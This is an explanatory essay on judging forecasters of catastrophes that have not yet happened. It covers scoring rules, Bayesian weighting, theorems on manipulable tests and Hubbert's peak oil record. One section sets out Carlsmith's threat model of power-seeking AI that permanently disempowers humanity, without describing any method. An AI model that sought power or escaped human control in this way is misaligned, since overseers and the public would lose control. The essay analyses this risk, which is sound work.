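# Judging forecasters of distant catastrophes before the outcome is known

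## What makes distant catastrophe forecasts hard to judge

A catastrophe forecast gives the probability of a disaster large enough to threaten a civilisation or the human species, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A forecast resolves when the facts show, by criteria set in advance, whether the event happened. Weather forecasts resolve in a day or two, but most people who read a forecast about the year 2100 will die before it resolves. If the event is human extinction and it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Governments, companies and individuals still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, so they must choose which forecasters to believe before the outcome is known.

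Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10–25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, recently said 10–20%, but added that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that the estimates of domain experts also differ by about a factor of ten from those of superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for top accuracy in earlier tournaments on mostly short-range questions.

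Suppose one informed person says 20% and another says 0.2%. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes being in roughly the position of someone who hears both, having joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute out of uncertainty about how much to worry. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign", and no dataset or agreed method produces it. Someone who ignores both numbers still has to decide how to act, and doing nothing about a risk is reasonable only if the risk is small or beyond anyone's influence. Hunches can also differ in quality, and evidence can bear on whether some people's deserve more trust than others'.

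### The claims inside one number

Forecasters who appear to disagree may be estimating different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives three reasons why published estimates are hard to compare: many experts name no time frame, they mean different things by "doom", and their answers depend heavily on their assumptions about technical progress and institutional responses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in comfort but can no longer steer the future. A person can put 1% on extinction and 20% on disempowerment without contradiction.

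Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to compare when they cover different periods. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk's column quotes the remark and a few lines later restates it as a chance by 2030. Other estimates run to 2100. If the risk in each year is a constant f, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Ten per cent over ten years then means about 1% a year, which would give a total risk of about 54% by 2100. Ten per cent by 2100 means only 0.14% a year. The real risk need not be constant, and might well peak when very capable systems arrive, but two people who both say "10%" can still imply annual risks that differ by a factor of seven.

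Even when the event and date are agreed, a catastrophe forecast combines several claims: that a capability will arrive, that it will be dangerous, that defences against it will fail, and that the result will be as bad as feared. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) wrote these out as six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The fourth column of the table, calculated from Carlsmith's figures, gives the chance of catastrophe given that the premise in that row and all those above it are true.

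| Claim | Premise | Probability | Chance of catastrophe once true | When the facts could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 8% | When such a system exists, possibly within a few years |
| | There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 10% | At about the same time |
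| It is dangerous | Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 25% | Gradually, through research and testing |
| | Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% | When such damage occurs |
| Defences fail | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 95% | At the catastrophe itself, or in 2070 if none comes |
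| The result is that bad | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | Perhaps never, since it is partly a judgment of value |

The probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his six premises multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His low-end and high-end values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, so one careful person's uncertainty covers much of the range over which public estimates differ.

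The breakdown shows why the same news can settle one dispute and barely affect another. One sceptic might accept all of Carlsmith's figures except the first, and give the capability a 2% chance of arriving by 2070, for a total of 0.16%. A second might accept the 65% chance of arrival but trust the defences, and give the fifth premise 1% instead of Carlsmith's 40%, for a similar total of 0.13%. If the capability then arrives, the first sceptic should move to 8%, but the second only to 0.2%. Forecasters call a question a crux when its answer would change someone's estimate of the final event or narrow a disagreement about it, so these two people have different cruxes. Public debate often mixes the two kinds of doubt. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the arguments that LeCun and Yampolskiy made in long interviews, and traces their dispute to how fast capability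 will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The two agree about what current systems can do, and both regard extinction as unacceptable.

Carlsmith lists several problems with multiplying the probabilities of premises. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to lower the result. They also find it hard to imagine having already learned that the earlier premises are true, so they underestimate how closely the later ones are connected to them. And a catastrophe could happen by a route that skips a premise, which makes the product a lower limit. Forecasting the conclusion in one step has a different problem, since it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path.

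How long a reader must wait to check a forecast depends on the claim, and estimates that run to 2100 will take decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) includes forecasts about nuclear war, made in 1997, that will not fully resolve until 2097. Claims about AI capability may resolve far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" on any day before then, but "no" only when the deadline passes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve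 quickly are of debatable relevance. The arrival of such capable AI in 2027 would partly avoid this problem by resolving a relevant question quickly, but it would leave open whether defences hold.

### Scoring a forecast that has resolved

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Two proper rules are the most widely used. In both, p is the stated probability and x is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

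Brier score = (p − x)²

Log score = −ln p if the event happened, and −ln(1 − p) if it did not

A lower score is better for both, as in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026). Other writers reverse the sign and treat scores as rewards. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) does this and also sums the Brier score over both possible outcomes, which doubles it for a yes-or-no question.

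Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance. If it happens, the Brier score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the log score is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If it doesn't, the Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81 and the log score is −ln 0.1 = 2.30.

Propriety matters because some natural-looking scoring rules reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome x. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for reporting 10% but only 0.10 for reporting zero, so the forecaster does better by hiding the risk altogether. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero, so the forecaster does better by reporting honestly.

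The two proper rules, the Brier score and the log score, treat very small probabilities differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.9801 and 0.9998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Gneiting and Raftery regard the log score's sensitivity to extreme cases as a drawback in weather forecasting, where a few unusual days can dominate an average score. That sensitivity is more useful to a reader of catastrophe forecasts, because a person who acts on 1% may take precautions that a person who acts on 0.01% would skip.

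A good average score reflects two abilities, calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones. If a forecaster is calibrated, events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Forecasters can achieve this without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 20 days out of 100, someone who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16. A better-informed neighbour says 80% on 20 of the days, of which 16 turn out wet, and 5% on the other 80, of which 4 do. The neighbour is just as well calibrated but also distinguishes likely rainy days from unlikely ones, and so gets a better score of 0.07. Such comparisons are fair only when both people answer the same questions, since anyone can look skilful by choosing easy ones.

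The person who always says 20% is reporting the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Calculating a base rate requires a reference class, a set of past cases to compare the new case with, and every candidate for human extinction by AI is open to dispute. If the class is new technologies, the base rate is zero, because none has wiped out humanity. Shendruk points to religious prophecies of the end of the world, which have all failed so far. But we would expect to see only failures, because a correct prophecy of extinction would have left no one to count it. Other writers compare the arrival of smarter-than-human machines with the arrival of humans among the other apes, which gave humans control over the fate of chimpanzees. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will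 control much of how they build AI.

Calibration is also of limited use here because it can only be measured across many forecasts. If someone gives a single catastrophe a 10% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may have been excellent or far too high.

### Credibility as a weight

A reader who cannot tell which forecaster is right can still divide trust between them and adjust the division as events come in. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, supplies the adjustment:

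new weight ∝ old weight × probability the forecaster gave to what happened

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"; the reader rescales the results so that the weights again add up to one.

Suppose forecasters A and B start with weights of 0.5 each. Both have given probabilities for a milestone, an event or measurement due well before the catastrophe. A gave it 60% and B gave it 20%, and it happens. Multiplying each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave produces 0.30 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. A made the outcome three times as probable as B did, so the likelihood ratio is three. For a later milestone, A says 70% and B says 40%, but it does not happen, so they gave the actual outcome 30% and 60%. Multiplying again produces 0.225 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. Each forecaster has now done better on one milestone, but A is still slightly ahead because the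 first result favored A by a factor of three and the second favored B by only a factor of two.

The log score gives the same result. A's two scores add up to 1.71 and B's to 2.12. The difference, 0.41, is the logarithm of 1.5, the factor by which the odds on A have risen. Gneiting and Raftery show that this holds for any kind of forecasting rule, as long as the forecasters fix their probabilities before the outcomes are known. When milestones are related, each new forecast should take the earlier outcomes into account, or the reader will count the same evidence twice.

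The formula does not supply the starting weights. A reader who began with 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B would end with only 0.14 on A after the same two milestones. Trust earned on one claim also may not carry over to another. If both milestones concerned AI capability while A and B differ about whether defences will hold, the results should change how much the reader trusts their views on capability, and perhaps little else. Tetlock and colleagues propose "Bayesian reputational bets", in which rival schools negotiate the stakes in advance, to stop the losing side from explaining a result away.

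Several kinds of evidence are available before a catastrophe forecast resolves. Earlier warnings of resource exhaustion, famine and war have a track record, as do some expert forecasts of ten years or more. Living forecasters have made short-range predictions, and many have made predictions about AI milestones. A reader can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another and whether they change sensibly in response to news. Intersubjective scores, which measure how well someone predicts other forecasters' judgments, can be ready within days. Karger and colleagues would use these scores alongside early-warning indicators, and would trust the scores only where they also help to predict things that can be checked.

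## What mathematics says about testing forecasters of rare events

The most common evidence about a catastrophe forecast is another year without the catastrophe. Bayes' rule shows how much such a year should shift a reader's trust from one forecaster to another. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk at 10% a year and forecaster B puts it at 1%. A gave a quiet year a probability of 0.90 and B gave it 0.99, so each quiet year multiplies the odds that B is right rather than A by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Ten quiet years multiply those odds by (0.99/0.90)^10, about 2.6. A reader who began with equal trust in both would then give B a 72% probability of being the right one.

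Small probabilities are much harder to tell apart than large ones. The table shows how far the forecaster who gives the lower probability gains on the other when their forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

| Annual risk according to each | Gain after 10 quiet years | After 20 | After 50 | Quiet years needed to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 2.6 | 6.7 | 117 | About 31 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1.09 | 1.2 | 1.6 | About 330 |
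| 0.1% and 0.01% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | About 3,300 |

If one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, 20 years without a catastrophe should raise an undecided reader's confidence in the lower forecast only from 50% to 55%. Even if the true risk is 1% a year, the chance of 20 such years is 82%, so the forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten will usually be slightly ahead after two decades.

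These figures assume that each forecaster expects the same risk every year. If a forecaster instead expects almost no danger until very capable AI exists, and a large danger soon afterwards, quiet years before that point are no evidence against the forecast.

The choice of scoring rule affects how much this evidence changes forecasters' scores. In a quiet year the Brier score is 0.0001 for the person who said 1% and 0.000001 for the person who said 0.1%, a gap of about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The log scores are 0.0101 and 0.0010, a gap of 0.009. If the two people also answer one ordinary question, saying 70% and 60%, and the event happens, that question separates them by as much as about 700 quiet years under the Brier score and about 17 under the log score. An average Brier score over a mixed set of questions therefore hides nearly everything that forecasters said about rare disasters.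 The log score keeps that information, but even after twenty quiet years the gap is only 0.18.

### When a correct call is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgment. This matters to readers who, because quiet years teach so little, look for forecasters who have already called some other shock. They explain that extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information, including the base rate, will seldom predict one, while a forecaster who overreacts to signals will predict them often and will sometimes be right. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that people who overlook this may give "forecaster of the year" awards to a series of cranks.

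Suppose, for example, that a shock comes in 5 years out of 100, and a warning sign appears before 4 of those 5 years but also before 19 of the 95 normal ones. A careful forecaster knows that only 4 of the 23 warnings, about 17%, precede a shock, and so never predicts one outright. An excitable forecaster predicts a shock after every warning. The excitable forecaster correctly predicts four shocks and the careful one predicts none, but the excitable forecaster is wrong in 20 of the 100 years, compared with 5 for the careful one.

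Denrell and Fang found the same pattern among professionals in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasts. They used predictions by roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data, having correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus was low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two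 periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Two laboratory experiments also gave results consistent with the model. According to Denrell, people whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their successes.

The survey evidence has weaknesses. A post on the investors' blog Daily Speculations reports a correlation of 0.53 between success on extreme outcomes and average forecast error, and argues that the measure of success makes such a correlation likely by chance. People who often stray far from the consensus will have both more extreme hits and larger errors. This describes the measure fairly, but it is also the mechanism Denrell and Fang propose, and it would mislead anyone who picks experts by their hits. The blog's other objection, that three years of data are too few, is harder to answer. No crisis on the scale of 2008 occurred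 in those years, so the study shows little about people who foresee events of that size.

The result also assumes that forecasters have similar information and that some overreact to it. If one of them has found a much better warning sign, which appears before 4 of the 5 shocks and only one normal year, then 4 of its 5 warnings are correct. Even a careful person would predict a shock after each warning, and success is then a sign of better information. Denrell similarly distinguishes tasks in which luck plays a large part, such as trading shares, from tasks like sprinting, where an Olympic winner has to be good even to qualify. Forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe is surely closer to trading. A reader can also examine the reasoning behind a forecast. FT Alphaville defends the economist Nouriel Roubini's 2006 warning about the American housing market on the ground that his argument, that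 a housing collapse would spread through the financial system, was instructive whether or not the recession was as severe as he expected.

Someone who foresaw one surprising advance in AI deserves credit for it, but a reader also needs to see that person's whole record, including how many other surprises they predicted that never came.

### Scoring only the disasters

An audience that remembers hits and forgets false alarms also gives forecasters a reason to predict calamity. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe. Forecasters can also be punished severely for not giving a warning. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for involuntary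 manslaughter. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation in which every outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. A second forecaster always reports the long-run average, which is zero. The "extremist" also knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error, so lower is better.

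| Forecaster | All 10,000 outcomes | Only the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

On the full set of outcomes, the extremist does about ten times worse than the perfect forecaster, but on the highest outcomes the extremist does better. Most of those outcomes were high because the unpredictable part happened to be large, and the extremist's constant exaggeration makes up for it.

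Judging probability forecasts only on the events that occurred also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance, a rival gives each 100%, and one event occurs. On that event, the calibrated forecaster's Brier score is 0.81 and the rival's is 0, the best possible score. Over all ten events, the calibrated forecaster averages 0.09 and the rival 0.90.

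*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that keeping all the cases does not remove the bias if the judge then sorts them by outcome. A shop that reviews its demand forecasts for the days when strawberries sold out by noon will find that they were too low, even if they were calibrated. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting by forecast instead, for example by collecting all the occasions on which someone said 10% and counting how many of the events happened.

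For human extinction, the selection works in the opposite direction. People can only ever see predictions of extinction fail, as with prophecies of the end of the world. A forecaster who gave extinction a probability of zero therefore always has the best score so far, whether or not such a low number was justified.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

Scoring every forecast over a long period removes the selection effect, but it may not expose a forecaster who knows nothing and wants to look like an expert. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a test. Someone who knows the true probabilities will pass it in the long run, but in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a rain forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass too, whatever the weather turns out to be.

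The trick requires randomness, because an opponent could defeat any fixed forecasting rule by making it rain whenever the rule gives less than 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. So the ignorant forecaster looks through their own record for two neighbouring forecasts with opposite errors. Suppose it has rained three more times than expected on the days they said 40%, and three fewer times than expected on the days they said 50%. The forecaster tosses a coin to decide which of the two to say next. If it rains, saying 40% would worsen that error by 0.6 and saying 50% would reduce the other error by 0.5. If it stays dry, saying 40% would reduce the first error by 0.4 and saying 50% would worsen the second by 0.5. Either way, the total error grows by only 0.05 on average, and a finer scale of forecasts makes this smaller still. The forecaster can always find such a pair once errors have built up,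 because a forecast of 0% can err only through too much rain and a forecast of 100% only through too little.

Later theorems extended this from calibration to almost any test of one person's running forecasts. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) summarises Alvaro Sandroni's 2003 result that if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test, an ignorant forecaster can devise forecasts that are also likely to pass it, whatever happens. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, and separately Eran Shmaya, then proved that an ignorant forecaster can manipulate every such sequential test.

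The general proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which chooses the process that produces the outcomes. The test must pass anyone who reports the true probabilities, so a forecaster who knew Nature's choice could pass. This also holds if Nature picks among several processes at random and the forecaster knows only the odds of each, because the mixture is itself a process. The forecaster therefore has a passing reply to every strategy Nature might use. Under suitable technical conditions, the minimax theorem then implies that even a forecaster who doesn't know Nature's strategy has a single random strategy that passes with high probability whatever Nature does.

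The theorems assume that the judge has no prior opinion about the process, insists on passing a true expert under every possible process, and sees only the forecasts actually made. Relaxing these assumptions can make testing possible again. A judge might require a complete theory on the first day, with a forecast for every course events might take. The title of Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) indicates that some tests of such theories cannot be gamed. A judge with a prior opinion can use a likelihood test. Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009) shows that this test will usually separate informed from uninformed experts. However, the test can reject an informed expert when the judge would quickly have learned the true probabilities anyway.

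*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) proposes a test in which experts must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp, testable prediction about future frequencies. An informed expert passes the test and an ignorant one cannot manipulate it, provided that experts may only offer theories that can be learned from data, as standard statistical models can. No such test is possible without that restriction.

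### Comparing two forecasters

Adding a second forecaster also changes the problem. Suppose one person repeatedly puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% while another puts it at 30%. Unemployment cannot rise on both 40% and 30% of those occasions, so at least one of them must eventually look wrong. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use this idea in a "cross-calibration" test, which groups occasions by the pair of forecasts made and checks how often the event happened in each group. A true expert is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert is present, a false one will fail unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a topological sense. This is different from being improbable, because there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to all possible processes.

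*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a different comparison. It gives the two experts equal weights, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the expert with the higher final weight. The proof against testing a lone expert fails here because the rival knows which process generates the outcomes, and so will outperform someone who can only prepare for a mixture of processes. The false expert is likely to lose unless their forecasts are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods. This exception matters little to someone who only wants good forecasts. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) supports the same kind of test by setting out properties that a comparison ought to have and showing that the likelihood ratio is essentially the only one that meets them.

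Both approaches need many forecasts on which the rival forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40% chance each month that unemployment will rise, another gives 30%, and 40% is correct. It takes about 133 forecasts on average, or eleven years of monthly figures, for the evidence to favor the first forecaster by 20 to 1. If they instead put the annual risk of a rare event at 1% and 0.1%, and 1% is correct, reaching 20 to 1 takes about 210 years on average.

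The likelihood comparison also cannot detect when both forecasters are uninformed, because it always picks a winner. Under Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version of cross-calibration, two false experts almost never pass together, but the test can also fail some true experts, and it assumes that false experts do not coordinate their random choices. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) cites a result by Olszewski and Sandroni in which two uninformed experts, acting independently, can both pass a comparative test even with unlimited data.

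Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that would make ignorant experts withdraw, even if the judge has only one outcome to score. It pays each expert according to how far their Brier score beats the rival's, plus a small bonus. An expert who knows the true probability expects to score at least as well as the rival, so with the bonus they always expect a profit. For an expert who knows only that the probability is between 0% and 20%, the safest forecast is 10%. But if the true probability is 0% or 20% and the rival knows it, the ignorant expert expects to lose 0.1², or 0.01, before the bonus, so any bonus below 0.01 leaves them with an expected loss. Choosing a forecast at random does not help, because it adds to the expected error.

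This contract relies on the strong assumptions that an ignorant expert judges offers only by the worst case and fears that the rival is informed. Two ignorant experts who give identical forecasts will collect the bonus. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) finds that contracts can also separate a lone expert from charlatans if the expert can acquire more information, which makes accepting the offer more attractive. But any contract must be able to pay out whether or not the event happens. If the event is human extinction, the experts have reason to care only about what they receive if it does not happen, and in that case Barreras and Riascos's contract pays the most for a forecast of zero.

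### When the event can happen only once

A pass-or-fail test based on a single event has almost no power, even against a forecaster who does not randomise. Suppose the test must pass a truthful expert at least 95% of the time. If an expert correctly says 10%, failing that forecast when the event happens would fail the expert 10% of the time, and failing it when the event doesn't happen would fail the expert 90% of the time. Both rates are above the 5% allowed, so the test must pass the forecast whatever happens. The same is true of every forecast between 5% and 95%, so anyone can say 10% about AI catastrophe and be certain of passing.

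Comparing two people works better, but mainly if the event happens. In Gowers's example, one informed person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 0.2%. If the catastrophe occurs, the odds favoring the first person over the second rise a hundredfold. If the deadline passes without one, the odds favoring the second rise by a factor of only about 1.25 (0.998/0.80). For nuclear war, Tetlock and colleagues have rescored forecasts under imagined histories as well as the real one.

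These results do not show that catastrophe forecasts are worthless or that the people who make them are dishonest. The theorems about manipulation concern the worst case, in which someone who knows nothing tries to beat the test, and the coin-tossing method needs a long record with constant feedback, which nobody has for extinction. People who publish such estimates are probably more often honestly mistaken than strategic. *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that a judge can test honest opinions whether or not the data would bring people who follow Bayes' rule to agree, but can test experts who may be strategic only where the data would produce that agreement. A catastrophe that has not yet happened does not by itself provide such data, so a reader who suspects strategic forecasting needs evidence from other questions.

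Earlier and more frequent events can supply some of this evidence, so readers have good reason to ask forecasters for dated predictions. But these events help compare forecasters only when their predictions differ. If two forecasters disagree a hundredfold about the probability of extinction but agree about everything that will happen before it, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly one for every earlier event, however many they predict.

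## The record of peak oil forecasts

Peak oil is the idea that oil production will reach a maximum and then decline for good because the oil in the ground is running out. Many forecasts of the peak named dates, and governments have long recorded oil production, so these forecasts are a useful test of how far one correct prediction should raise trust in a forecaster. The most famous forecast gave 1970 as a possible year for the American peak. Production did peak that year, but the United States now produces about 40% more crude oil than it did then.

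### How Hubbert dated the peak

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), a paper for a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, started from two facts about any resource of fixed size. Production begins at zero and returns to zero when the resource runs out. The area under a graph of annual production equals the total amount ever produced, which cannot exceed the amount originally in the ground. So anyone who knows past production and can estimate the eventual total can calculate the area under the rest of the curve.

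Hubbert estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of crude oil in total. He took another geologist's estimate of 110 billion for land, raised it to 130 billion because companies had become better at extracting oil, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. Each rectangle on his graph represented 25 billion barrels, so the area under the whole curve had to equal six rectangles, and past production already filled a little more than two. Production was still rising, but the slow decline of old fields would take up much of the remaining area, so Hubbert concluded that the peak had to come in about 1965.

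Simple arithmetic gives the same date. A symmetric curve peaks when half the oil is gone, here 75 billion barrels. The United States had produced 52.5 billion by the start of 1956 and was producing about 2.5 billion a year, so at that rate it would reach 75 billion in nine years.

Hubbert drew a second curve in case his total was 50 billion barrels too low. That curve peaked in about 1970, the date that made him famous. According to *hubberts curve piqued interest* in AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, he chose the extra 50 billion arbitrarily. Raising the total by a third delayed the peak by only five years, so a correct date would be weak evidence that the total was right.

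Hubbert assumed a world total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil and a peak in about 2000, at two and a half times the production rate when he made the forecast. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* (2011) gives that peak as 12.5 billion barrels a year.

### What happened to production

American crude production peaked in 1970 at 9.64 million barrels a day, or 3.5 billion barrels a year. By 2008 it had fallen by about half. It rose in 2009 for the first time since 1991, according to the Department of Energy's *Crude Oil Production in the U.S.* The rise came as companies learned to drill horizontally through shale and crack the rock with high-pressure fluid. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018. It fell in 2020 and 2021 but set a new record in each year from 2023 to 2025. It averaged 13.7 million barrels a day in both 2025 and the first half of 2026, according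 to *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), from the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency. The agency's October forecast for all of 2026 is 13.9 million.

| | Hubbert's forecast in 1956 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Year of US crude oil peak | About 1965, or 1970 with the higher total | 1970, until production passed that level in 2018 |
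| Height of US peak | About 3.0 billion barrels a year with the higher total | 3.5 billion in 1970, 4.96 billion in 2025 |
| Total US crude oil ever produced | 150 billion barrels, or 200 billion | About 258 billion by the end of 2025, and still rising |
| US natural gas peak | About 14 trillion cubic feet a year, around 1970 | 39 trillion in 2025 |
| World oil peak | 12.5 billion barrels a year, around 2000 | 21.7 billion in 1977, about 39 billion in 2025 including other liquid fuels |

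The 258 billion barrels are the sum of EIA figures for 2022 to 2025 and the total of 239 billion through 2021 in Deming's *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (2023). Deming, a geophysicist, is a partisan critic. He traces Hubbert's errors to his youthful enthusiasm for technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, and blames peak oil theory for wasteful spending on alternatives to oil. His production figures mostly agree with official data; he gives 4.5 billion barrels for 2019, and EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* gives 4.49 billion.

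Deming overstates two points. He writes that production declined "systematically" for 38 years after 1970, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Overview of U.S. Petroleum Production, Imports, Exports, and Consumption* shows it rising from 8.37 million barrels a day in 1975 to 8.97 million in 1985, largely because of new fields in Alaska. He also describes 200 billion barrels as the absolute upper limit that Hubbert contemplated. In the 1956 paper, Hubbert only considers what would follow if the lower figure were 50 billion barrels too small, although by Deming's account he still insisted in 1967 that the total would not exceed 200 billion.

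World production of crude oil and other liquid fuels averaged about 106 million barrels a day in 2025, according to an EIA estimate in Shafaq News' *Global oil inventories to swell through 2026, EIA warns* (2025). Production then fell sharply during the war in Iran. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), citing International Energy Agency (IEA) data, reports that it averaged 8 million barrels a day less from March to September 2026 than a year earlier, before recovering to 105.4 million in October. The oil had not run out, although on a graph the drop could look like the long-awaited peak. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) estimates that in May, the worst point, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz led Gulf producers to shut off wells that could have supplied 10.9 million barrels a day.

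### How a correct date supported a wrong model

Hubbert's main opponent was Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists 1960s estimates by McKelvey and his colleagues of an eventual American total of around 600 billion barrels or more, with one of up to 1,000 billion. After American production peaked in 1970 and an Arab oil embargo caused shortages in 1973, opinion moved to Hubbert's side. President Jimmy Carter warned in 1977 that oil was running out and that world production could probably rise for only another six or eight years. McKelvey, by then director of the Survey, resigned under pressure. In 1990 the National Academy of Sciences called Hubbert's theory a "mathematical proof".

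After US oil production peaked around 1970, a judge in 1975 would have had good reason to trust Hubbert more than before. Suppose the judge initially gave equal weight to two views: that Hubbert's estimate of total recoverable oil was right, and that oil was so plentiful that production would keep growing for decades. A peak around 1970 has a probability of 60% under the first view and 10% under the second. Once the peak occurs, Bayes' rule raises the weight on Hubbert's estimate from 50% to 86%. But it was a mistake to treat the peak as evidence that the total was fixed.

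A third view is that production from known kinds of oil field will peak around 1970, but a new technology may later open up another kind. Under this view, the peak also has a 60% probability. If all three views start with equal weight, observing the peak raises Hubbert's total and the new-technology view to 46% each. The judge can then rule out continuous growth with some confidence but has learned nothing about whether the decline will last.

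Waiting until 2005 would have done little to help a judge choose between the two surviving views, because both allowed for decades of falling production. They differed on whether a new kind of oil would reverse the decline, and production data gave no evidence on that until 2009. A judge who had never considered the third view would have grown steadily more confident in the wrong one.

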